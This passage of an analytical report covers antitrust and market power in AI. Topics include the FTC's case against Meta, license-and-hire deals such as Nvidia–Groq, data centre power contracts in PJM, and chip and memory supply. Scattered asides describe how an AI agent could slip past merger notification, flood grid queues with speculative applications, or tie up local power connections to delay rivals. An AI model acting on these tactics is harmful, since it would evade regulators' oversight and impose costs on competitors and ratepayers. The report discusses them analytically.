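A purchase can also reduce competition when the buyer keeps the product. Facebook (now Meta) paid $1 billion for the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete". The FTC reviewed both purchases and let them go ahead.

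The European Commission cleared the WhatsApp purchase too. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for wrongly saying that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. An AI agent that never deceived anyone would have had to give the correct answer, but the Commission said it would have cleared the deal even with that answer.

Regulators can clear an acquisition and still sue over it later. In December 2020 the FTC sued Meta under section 2 of the Sherman Act, claiming that it had kept a monopoly by buying the companies that threatened it. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", which included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial.

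Boasberg's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), found that Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spend most of their Instagram time watching short videos, mainly from strangers, much like those on TikTok. TikTok arrived in the United States only in 2018, but by early 2025 it had more than 170 million American users a month. According to Kellogg Hansen (2025), one of the law firms in the case, Boasberg also relied on experiments, service outages and India's ban on TikTok, which showed users moving between the apps. He put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Meta's apps, which left Meta without a monopoly. Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* quotes a passage in which he says that adding TikTok alone would have been enough to reach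 that conclusion.

Boasberg's ruling depended on the date as much as on the market. He asked whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, because the FTC had sued under a statute that applies when a defendant "is violating" the law or is about to. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes him as accepting that a separate market may have existed when the FTC approved the purchases, and even when it sued. He therefore never decided whether the purchases had harmed competition.

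The FTC appealed in January 2026. In May it argued that the judge should have looked at the market as it was when the FTC sued (Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). More than two dozen state attorneys general supported the agency. The appeal was still pending on 27 August, when the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, filed a brief for Meta (*WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, 2026).

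Boasberg's approach makes sense for a break-up, which can only affect future competition. If TikTok already competes with Instagram, selling Instagram may achieve little. But under his rule a monopolist can buy its closest rival, keep the extra profits for years and escape a break-up if a new competitor appears before the trial. AI markets change faster than social media did, so the rule could protect many buyers of AI companies. The same appeals court asked in the Microsoft case whether Netscape's browser was a threat at the time Microsoft acted against it, but Microsoft still had its monopoly when that case went to trial.

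### How a license-and-hire deal works

In a **license-and-hire deal**, also called a reverse acquihire, a large company gets most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. The usual steps are:

1. The large company pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The licence is normally non-exclusive, so the start-up can sell the same rights to others.
2. The founders and leading engineers resign and join the large company. The start-up agrees not to sue over their departure.
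3. The start-up passes much of the licence fee to its investors and staff, who get paid roughly as if someone had bought the company.
4. The start-up continues under new managers, often with a different business.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of mergers above a certain size and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. The threshold is $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026), so an AI agent could buy twenty unrelated start-ups for $100 million each without notifying either agency.

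A license-and-hire deal may not have to be reported, whatever its price. The Act covers purchases of voting shares, controlling interests in other kinds of business, and assets. Employees are not assets, and lawyers generally don't treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset purchase, because the owner keeps the technology and can license it again. The agencies can still investigate and challenge a deal that didn't have to be reported, as WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) points out, but they may learn of it only after the staff have moved.

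### Four deals

The figures for the first three deals come from press reports at the time.

| Deal | Price | Who moved | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most of about 70 staff | A small company that turned from a consumer chatbot to business software |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake | The chief executive and a small group of staff | Most of the company, which soon lost major customers |
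| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others | The product and about 250 staff, which another start-up, Cognition, bought within days |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion | The founder, the president and many key employees | An independent company under a new chief executive |

Meta bought shares in Scale AI rather than a licence, but the deal still avoided the usual trigger for notifying regulators because the shares carried no votes. Scale prepared training data for many AI developers, including Meta's competitors. Google and OpenAI stopped working with Scale after the deal because a supplier half-owned by Meta might learn too much about their plans. Meta's competitors therefore lost an independent supplier, although Scale had not refused to serve them.

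Groq designs chips for inference. Nvidia, which has about 90% of the market for high-end data centre graphics chips, took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's designs and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. In a letter to Nvidia, two Democratic senators put the price at $20 billion (Warren and Blumenthal, 2026). But according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia's annual report lists $13 billion at closing and $4 billion payable within a year.

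Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion of that as technology. It recorded $14.4 billion, about 85%, as **goodwill**, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to any particular asset. Goodwill includes the value of a team that already works together and anything a buyer pays to avoid facing a competitor. American accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company buys a business, so the accounts cast doubt on the idea that Nvidia merely licensed technology and hired some people. They don't settle the antitrust question, because antitrust law uses a different test.

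The senators also report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some tasks, but that talks ended after Nvidia's deal and OpenAI then agreed to use a large amount of Nvidia's inference capacity. This suggests that customers lost a real alternative. But the deal was not a killer acquisition, because Nvidia announced a processor using Groq's technology in March 2026.

### What regulators have done

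The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger under British law. Microsoft had acquired Inflection's team, its know-how and a licence to its technology, which together amounted to part of a business. Buyers therefore can't count on avoiding British merger law by hiring people instead of buying shares. The regulator cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and was not a strong competitor.

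The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger but could not review it. Seven member states had asked it to, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. In 2025 the outgoing head of the Commission's competition department encouraged countries to refer more hiring deals, but that will work only where national law lets them review such deals.

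The US Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says the department wants to know whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department could seek a fine but probably won't try to undo the deal. The maximum fine for failing to notify is about $53,000 a day, so a full year would cost Nvidia around $19 million, or about 0.1% of what it agreed to pay.

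Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects the department to have trouble proving its case, because it would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger even though no company changed hands. Warren and Blumenthal point to a federal regulation that requires the agencies to disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and look at the substance of the deal. Because that rule depends on purpose, it might not cover an AI agent that was told to get a team working as soon as possible and chose a licence and job offers only because they close fastest.

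The agencies may change the notification rules. In March 2026 they asked for comments on whether the rules should cover acquihires and some non-exclusive licences, because they had seen deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable", according to the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk warns in *Antitrust agencies request public comment* (2026) that such a rule would be hard to write without also covering many ordinary business deals. Ferguson said in June that the FTC was still studying whether its existing powers were enough.

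Meanwhile the agencies have less information about the deals that companies do report. A federal court in Texas threw out their new, more detailed notification form in February 2026, a year after it took effect. The agencies have appealed, but for now companies can use the previous form, which is nearly fifty years old.

### The case for letting these deals happen

Most successful start-ups never sell shares to the public, so founders and investors usually get their money by selling the company. If regulators made these sales harder, investors might fund fewer start-ups. Blocking a sale can also leave a weak company worse off. In January 2024, Amazon dropped its plan to buy the robot vacuum maker iRobot after the European Commission objected. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

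Cunningham and colleagues accept that the prospect of a sale can encourage people to start companies, but only if the founders receive part of the incumbent's gain. In the earlier example, founders would have no extra reason to start a company if the price were $5 million, but a strong one if it were $30 million. The higher price would also encourage them to imitate the incumbent's product, since the incumbent pays most to remove close competitors.

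A license-and-hire deal has two further defences. Groq still exists and can license its chips to others, and Nvidia could have tried to hire the engineers one by one without paying Groq's investors anything. The senators reply to the first that a licence is worth much less to anyone else now that the people who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia. That seems right for chips, which need a new design every year or two. Losing the staff would matter less for a finished technology that another company could use without help.

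The payments also don't reach everyone. Many of Windsurf's remaining employees reportedly got nothing from the $2.4 billion Google paid, and all of them shared in the proceeds only when Cognition bought the company.

### Why people are harder to control than assets

Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, worries that companies may hire experts mainly to keep them away from competitors, which he described as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". This is expensive to keep up because the company has to pay the experts every year and match rivals' offers, whereas someone who corners silver buys each bar only once. Suppose a company employs 100 leading researchers at $5 million a year each, and a rival offers ten of them $6 million. Hiring all ten would cost the rival $60 million a year. If the first company raises everyone's pay to match, it spends $100 million a year on top of the $500 million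 it already pays, and another rival can outbid it again the next year.

The law also protects people who want to leave. American courts won't order employees to keep working, and since 1872 California, where many leading AI companies are based, has generally refused to enforce **non-compete agreements**, in which employees promise not to join a competitor. Many other states enforce reasonable ones. The FTC adopted a national ban in 2024, but a court struck it down before it took effect. Companies that can't enforce non-competes rely instead on shares granted over several years, and employees who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet received. Trade secret law stops departing engineers from taking designs or code, but not from using their general skills.

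Hiring is a poor way to control a whole field, because experts change jobs and new people acquire the same skills. It works much better for removing one competitor. A start-up that loses its founders and best engineers on the same day may need years to rebuild, even if all of them later leave their new employer. An AI agent that could do the engineers' work itself would have less reason to hire them, but it would need more compute.

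## Long-term contracts for data centre electricity

More compute needs more electricity, and a company can often build a data centre faster than it can get power to the site. A data centre that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, about as much as 830,000 American homes. A one-gigawatt nuclear reactor that runs 92% of the time produces 8.06 terawatt-hours a year, so the data centre would need about 9% more electricity than the reactor produces.

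### Why new supply is slow

A data centre takes a year or two to build. A new power plant first has to wait in a queue while the grid operator studies which lines and substations it would overload. American plants that opened in recent years had typically waited about five years between applying to connect and starting up. The last two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took more than ten years to build. Gas plants are quicker to build, but only a few companies make large turbines, and they already have orders to fill until around 2030. Large transformers can take two to four years to arrive.

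The shortage is most visible in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW, according to the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power and transmission between states. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortage to this growth and "global supply chain friction".

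### Which contracts add power

| Arrangement | How it works | Effect on supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power purchase agreement | The buyer takes a plant's output for many years on agreed terms. | Adds supply if the contract gets a new plant built |
| Nuclear restart | The contract pays for reopening a closed reactor. | Adds supply |
| Nuclear extension | The contract keeps a working reactor open. | Preserves supply, but only if the reactor would otherwise have closed |
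| Purchase of a developer | The buyer acquires a company that builds power plants. | Adds supply only if the company then builds more than it would have |
| On-site generation | The data centre runs its own turbines or fuel cells. | Adds supply, but uses turbines that others have ordered |
| Colocation | The data centre sits beside a power plant, which supplies it there. | Adds supply if the plant is new and diverts it if the plant is old |

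Many **power purchase agreements** are purely financial. Suppose a data centre and a wind farm agree on $70 per megawatt-hour. The data centre buys its power from the grid at the market price P and pays the wind farm 70 − P, or receives P − 70 if P is above 70. Its total cost is P + (70 − P) = $70 per megawatt-hour at any market price. The wind farm gets a steady income that its developer can borrow against, which often makes it possible to build.

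Buying a power developer is vertical integration. Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed in December 2025 to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which builds power plants and data centres together.

In a colocation deal, a data centre **behind the meter** takes power directly from the plant, before it reaches the grid. One **in front of the meter** receives its power over the grid and pays transmission charges like any other customer.

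A data centre that contracts for the output of an existing plant leaves the region with the same spare capacity as one that buys from the grid. Suppose a region has 100 GW of plants and 90 GW of peak demand. If a new 1 GW data centre takes the whole output of an existing 1 GW plant, everyone else has 99 GW of supply for 90 GW of demand. If it buys from the grid instead, the region has 100 GW of supply for 91 GW of demand. Spare capacity falls from 10 GW to 9 GW in both cases, because the data centre adds 1 GW of demand either way. The contract determines who pays for the grid and who gets power first in a shortage.

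### Amazon at the Susquehanna nuclear plant

In March 2024 Amazon paid Talen Energy $650 million for a data centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Talen owns 90% of the plant, which can produce about 2,500 MW, and agreed to supply the campus with up to 960 MW from behind the meter. The plant's connection agreement allowed only 300 MW for a colocated customer, so PJM asked FERC to approve an amendment raising the limit to 480 MW.

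Exelon and American Electric Power, which own neighbouring utilities, objected that the data centre would still depend on the grid, for example when a reactor shut down unexpectedly, but would pay nothing towards it. They estimated that this could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers, a figure Talen rejected.

FERC rejected the amendment by two votes to one on 1 November 2024. An agreement that departs from PJM's standard terms needs a special justification, such as a specific reliability problem or a novel legal issue, and the majority found that PJM had not given one. Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, added that colocation could have large effects on reliability and on customers' bills. The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented and called the decision a step backward for reliability and national security. FERC did not ban colocation or decide whether the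 $140 million estimate was right, and it left the existing 300 MW in place.

In June 2025 Amazon and Talen announced a new contract for up to 1,920 MW until 2042, which Talen valued at $18 billion. Because of the refusal, the power would now travel over the grid ("in front of the meter") and Amazon would pay for transmission. Amazon still contracted for twice as much power as before, about three quarters of the plant's capacity.

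Two other large contracts in the PJM region show how much the effect on supply can vary.

| Buyer and seller | Capacity | Length | New supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Talen, 2025 | 1,920 MW | Until 2042 | None at first, though the companies are studying new reactors |
| Microsoft and Constellation, 2024 | 835 MW | 20 years | All of it, from restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island |
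| Meta and Vistra, 2026 | 2,609 MW | 20 years | 433 MW, from upgrades at three nuclear plants |

The Three Mile Island reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and Constellation said in 2025 that it aimed to restart the reactor in 2027. Together the three contracts cover 5,364 MW, of which 1,268 MW, or 24%, is new.

### New rules for colocation

After the Susquehanna case, FERC examined PJM's rules more broadly, and in December 2025 it found them unjust because they were unclear about what a colocated customer had to pay for. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* lists four kinds of transmission service that PJM must now offer. The customer can pay for full grid service, take interruptible service until the necessary upgrades are ready, reserve a fixed amount of grid power, or take a set amount only when the grid has spare capacity. A 500 MW data centre that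 wants 100 MW of guaranteed backup can therefore pay for 100 MW instead of 500, with a penalty if it takes more.

The order favours new plants over old ones. If a new 1,000 MW plant will send 900 MW to a co-located data centre and 100 MW to the grid, PJM has to study only the 100 MW going to the grid (Mondaq's *FERC directs revisions to enable co-located load data centers and generation*). An existing plant can't withdraw its power from the grid until every upgrade needed to keep the grid reliable is in service, and the plant's owner must pay for those upgrades (BCLP's *FERC directs PJM to facilitate faster integration of large electric loads*). FERC set the terms of the three new services in June 2026 (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC addresses arguments on rehearing and requires additional PJM tariff revisions*, 2026).

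### Rules for other large customers

Most data centres are not beside a power plant and rely on the grid. In June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and the five other grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for large customers. It proposed to define these as new sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. It wanted clearer application procedures, cheaper service for customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is strained, and agreements that make large customers pay for upgrades built for them. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders did not go as far as the Trump administration had wanted.

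PJM's own plan for the shortage was to cut power first to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it on 9 October 2026, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). That left decisions about cutting off data centres largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*).

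In November five grid operators filed proposals with FERC for connecting large electricity customers. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) calls the proposals sweeping. PJM would study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). FERC still has to rule on the proposals.

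Some states have been more lenient. Texas, which runs most of its grid outside FERC's authority, adopted rules for connecting data centres in September 2026 after dropping a proposed non-refundable fee and extending developers' deadlines (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

### What happened to PJM's capacity prices

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, on top of what they earn for the electricity they produce. It sets this payment, called the capacity price, at auction in dollars per megawatt per day, and customers pay it through their bills. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

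| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) | $16.4 billion |

In the latest auction, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability target, and new plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW. PJM says it will have thinner reserves as a result, but that blackouts aren't certain. At the capped price of $325 per MW per day, a data centre that needs 1,000 MW of capacity pays $119 million a year, up from $11 million at the 2024/25 price. That is little to a company spending tens of billions of dollars on the data centre, but households and factories pay the same rate.

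Joseph Bowring runs Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets. He estimates that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of PJM's latest capacity auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four (Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026)). Bowring wants data centres to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres, but he says PJM's current rules make that impossible.

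Much of the increase came from forecasts of data centres that had not been built. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports the monitor's finding that speculative forecasts had raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centres had raised them by 4%. A developer that wants one 500 MW site can apply to five utilities and build wherever it gets connected first. If every utility counts the request, the forecast includes 2,500 MW of demand, and the developer's competitors pay more for capacity too. An AI agent could submit many such applications without lying.

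Utilities have since cut their forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to cover the shortage, but analysts at the bank Jefferies said it might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

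The industry's defenders say the monitor blames data centres for a problem that was already coming. Brent Nelson of the energy consultancy Ascend Analytics called the monitor's argument "largely a red herring", because any growth in demand would eventually have required new plants and prices high enough to pay for them (Ascend Analytics' *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis*). The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told FERC that the grid also suffers from constrained transmission and local opposition to new infrastructure. Data centres accounted for only 9% of PJM's total wholesale power costs in the first part of 2026 (*Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, Howland, 2026). PJM's adoption of a stricter way of rating plants for 2025/26 also contributed to that year's price jump.

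Nelson is probably right about the long run, but data centres brought the shortage forward by years, and high prices haven't yet attracted many new plants. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) explains that investors are wary because they don't know how many data centres will appear or how PJM will change its rules. PJM warns that the price cap may also deter them. But without the cap, the monitor estimates in Utility Dive, the 2027/28 auction would have cost customers another $9.9 billion.

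### Could anyone corner a region's electricity?

No buyer is close to controlling PJM's electricity supply. PJM has about 202,000 MW of capacity, so Amazon's contract covers less than 1% of it, and the three contracts in the table together cover 2.7%. A buyer also can't hoard electricity as the Hunts hoarded silver, because storing large amounts for more than a few hours is very expensive. If Amazon left its data centres switched off, Susquehanna would normally send the power to other customers.

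The owners of power plants have more leverage than the buyers. A supplier is **pivotal** if the market can't meet its needs without that supplier. In the latest auction, suppliers offered 139,595 megawatts in total and the market needed about 145,149, so every supplier was pivotal. By the formula for withholding supply, an owner with 7% of the supply would gain by holding some back if the elasticity of demand were below 0.07, which it could be in a severe shortage.

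PJM has rules against this that the silver market lacked in 1979. Most existing plants must take part in the auction. PJM and the monitor review any plant that stays out without an excuse and can refer its owner to FERC for investigation. PJM also tests whether suppliers have market power. The whole region failed that test in July 2026, so PJM limited the prices existing plants could ask for. The price cap removes most of the remaining incentive to hold back capacity. With the price already at the $325 cap, an owner that held back 1,000 MW would lose $119 million a year and gain nothing on its other plants.

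Local utilities have a **duty to serve** customers in their area on published terms, without unjust discrimination. Unlike a silver dealer, who could sell every bar to the Hunts, a utility can't promise its whole supply to one AI company and turn away the next. State regulators set its rates, mostly according to its costs, so it can't simply auction its connections to the highest bidder. It also can't refuse to carry other sellers' power, the way Otter Tail did. Independent plant owners such as Talen, however, can sell their output to whoever offers the best contract.

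The duty to serve also protects data centres. PJM's market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centres only when it can supply them reliably, but FERC unanimously refused, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026). The duty makes it hard for one company to take all the power, but it also makes it hard to stop many companies from requesting more than the grid can reliably supply.

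A duty to serve doesn't set a deadline, however, and a connection in 2032 may be worth very little to an AI company. Spare capacity on a local grid is also much easier to use up than a region's whole supply. The Ohio utility AES expects more than 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. Three campuses of 2 GW each would account for almost all of that. An AI agent that bought land with early connection dates there could keep its owner's competitors waiting for years, although they could still build in another state.

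## Control of AI chips and memory

A data centre with a grid connection still needs chips, and only a few companies can supply the most advanced ones. Most AI chips pass through the following stages.

| Stage | What happens | Leading company and share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Engineers plan the processor's circuits. | Nvidia, about 90% of high-end data centre graphics chips |
| Lithography machines | A toolmaker builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. | ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips |
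| Fabrication | A factory makes the chips on silicon discs called wafers. | TSMC, about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 |
| Packaging | A factory mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base. | TSMC, most of the advanced packaging for AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | A memory maker stacks chips that feed data to the processor quickly. | SK Hynix, 50% in the second quarter of 2026 |
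| Cloud | A company installs the chips and rents them out. | Amazon, just under 30% of all cloud revenue in 2025 |

The lead in memory can change quickly. SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fell from 64% to 50% in a year, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33% (Counterpoint Research, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, 2026). The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). Nvidia depends on these suppliers too. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected Nvidia to buy the newest memory from all three large makers, because none could meet its needs alone.

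### Who owns the compute

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Google held about 25%, three quarters of that on chips it designed (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*). Those chips made up about 19% of all AI compute, so Nvidia's share by this measure can't be much above 80%.

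The best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little compute and rent most of what they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

Hoarding compute works poorly because the world keeps making more of it. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a company that owns half of it and stops buying will have 20% after one year and 8% after two. To keep its share, it would have to buy half of all new chips every year. Control over production lasts longer than ownership of chips, so the early stages of the supply chain are better chokepoints than the data centres.

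### How Nvidia keeps its customers

Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with the company's CUDA software and have to adapt them before they will run well on other chips. This resembles the applications barrier that protected Windows. Suppose the adaptation costs $50 million and a rival's chip is $5,000 cheaper. Switching then saves money only for a customer that needs more than 10,000 chips, so small customers have much less reason to switch than large ones. AI agents that write software well could lower the cost of switching for everyone. Nvidia said in 2024 that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best.

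When chips are scarce, Nvidia also decides who gets them first. For example, a cloud company that needs 100,000 chips might be able to save $50 million by buying 10,000 of them from a rival. But if Nvidia then delivered the other 90,000 three months late, the company would lose about $394 million in revenue, assuming each chip earns $2 an hour. Fear of such a delay could keep the company with Nvidia even though no contract requires it to stay. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia put pressure on buyers, but nobody has proved that it did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the company tries to allocate chips fairly and avoids sending them to data centres that aren't ready. Nvidia's largest customers have some power over it, since four or five of them provide about half of its data centre revenue.

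Nvidia's third advantage is that it can afford to invest in its own customers. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which would get at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ropes in Samsung, SK Hynix to source memory chips for Stargate*. By early 2026 the full investment appeared unlikely, according to the technology journalist Morales. Such deals are cheaper for Nvidia than they look. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a start-up that spends it all on Nvidia chips costing $2.5 billion to make, Nvidia gets $10 billion of shares for $2.5 billion. A rival whose chips cost $5 billion to make would pay twice as much for the same stake. The advantage disappears if Nvidia could have sold those chips to someone else for cash, as it often can during a shortage. Nvidia said in 2025 that its investments would not affect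 supply to other customers.

CUDA is probably the most durable of these advantages, because it will still matter when chips are plentiful. It is also the hardest to challenge under American law, which lets a company keep customers it won with a better product.

### OpenAI's memory agreements

In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of DRAM, which is the working memory in almost every computer and is also used to make HBM. OpenAI (2025) said the two companies planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", but did not say it would buy any particular amount.

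Tom's Hardware put the target of 900,000 wafers a month at around 40% of world DRAM output. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) reports that a South Korean presidential adviser said the target was for 2029. It equalled 69% of the roughly 1.3 million wafers a month that Samsung and SK Hynix together could process in February 2026.

The agreements did not oblige OpenAI to buy the memory. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes the figure as a production target rather than a binding order. None of the three companies appears to have published how much memory OpenAI has received. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman visited both suppliers again at the end of October 2026, but neither announced a new memory deal (TechRadar, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*). By then Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027.

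Memory prices had started rising before the agreements. Micron, the third large maker, raised its prices by 30% in September 2025. In November, TrendForce (2025) forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise another 45 to 50% in one quarter. By the third quarter of 2026, global DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped had grown by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The average price was therefore about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

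### A corner, a hedge or ordinary demand?

Burch, who writes for an investment firm's research arm, suspects that OpenAI was trying to corner the memory market. At the target rate it would get 10.8 million wafers a year, but she estimates that a 10-gigawatt group of data centres needs only about 3 million. She suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to make memory too expensive for people to run AI models on their own phones and laptops.

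Burch's estimate is rough. Her inputs, 3 million circuit boards at half a wafer each, give 1.5 million wafers rather than 3 million. She also compares a full year at the 2029 rate with a single 10-gigawatt project. By mid-October 2025, OpenAI had announced plans for about 26 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which would need 3.9 to 7.8 million wafers at 1.5 to 3 million per 10 gigawatts. Newer machines also use more memory, and Nvidia's latest has nearly three times as much DRAM per central processor as the one before. OpenAI may still have asked for more than it needed, but the excess was probably much smaller than Burch thinks.

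A bigger problem for the theory is that OpenAI had no way to squeeze anyone. The Hunts owned more than half of the deliverable silver and held contracts that forced sellers to find more, whereas OpenAI had letters of intent, which gave it no memory and no right to any. It still had to buy most of its memory, directly or through the cloud companies it rents from, so higher prices hurt it too. There is no evidence that it hoarded or resold memory.

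Ordinary demand explains more of the price rise. 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* that North American cloud companies kept ordering extra server memory even after negotiating multi-year supply agreements. AI agents have added to this demand because they need more central processors alongside the AI chips, and those processors use conventional DRAM, the standard type in servers and PCs. Revenue from conventional DRAM rose 500% in a year.

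The agreements look most like a hedge against a shortage that was already developing, but they may have worsened the shortage. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that even a non-binding request of that size changed what manufacturers produced and charged. An AI agent could have a similar effect by publishing an honest but ambitious forecast of what its owner might buy.

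When large buyers hedge, they also shift the cost of a shortage onto everyone else. Long-term contracts with price caps now cover about half of all DRAM purchases. With an elasticity of demand of 0.2, a 10% shortfall raises the price by about 50% if all buyers pay the same. If half have capped prices and don't cut their purchases, the other half must buy 20% less, and their price rises by about 100%. PC and phone makers may therefore pay much more for memory, even if nobody intended to raise their costs.

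### Hugging Face and the open investigations

Nvidia has also been buying companies that distribute AI software. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. That is about 86 times the company's annual revenue of $150 million. Shareholders would get about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would go towards retaining employees (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026)). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform independent and not to favour its own chips.

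According to Reuters' sources, the Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). If Nvidia's own chips always got new features and clear instructions first, many developers would choose them for convenience, even if models built for other chips were still allowed. A promise of equal treatment may not prevent this, because an outsider can't easily tell deliberate neglect of other chips from a shortage of engineers.

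The Hugging Face deal may escape European review because the company is so small. EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU (Bologa 2026, *AI Antitrust*). The EU reviewed and cleared Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai in 2024 even though Run:ai was below the threshold, and Nvidia has challenged the EU's right to review that purchase. If Nvidia wins, regulators will probably find it harder to review the Hugging Face deal.

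| Inquiry | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
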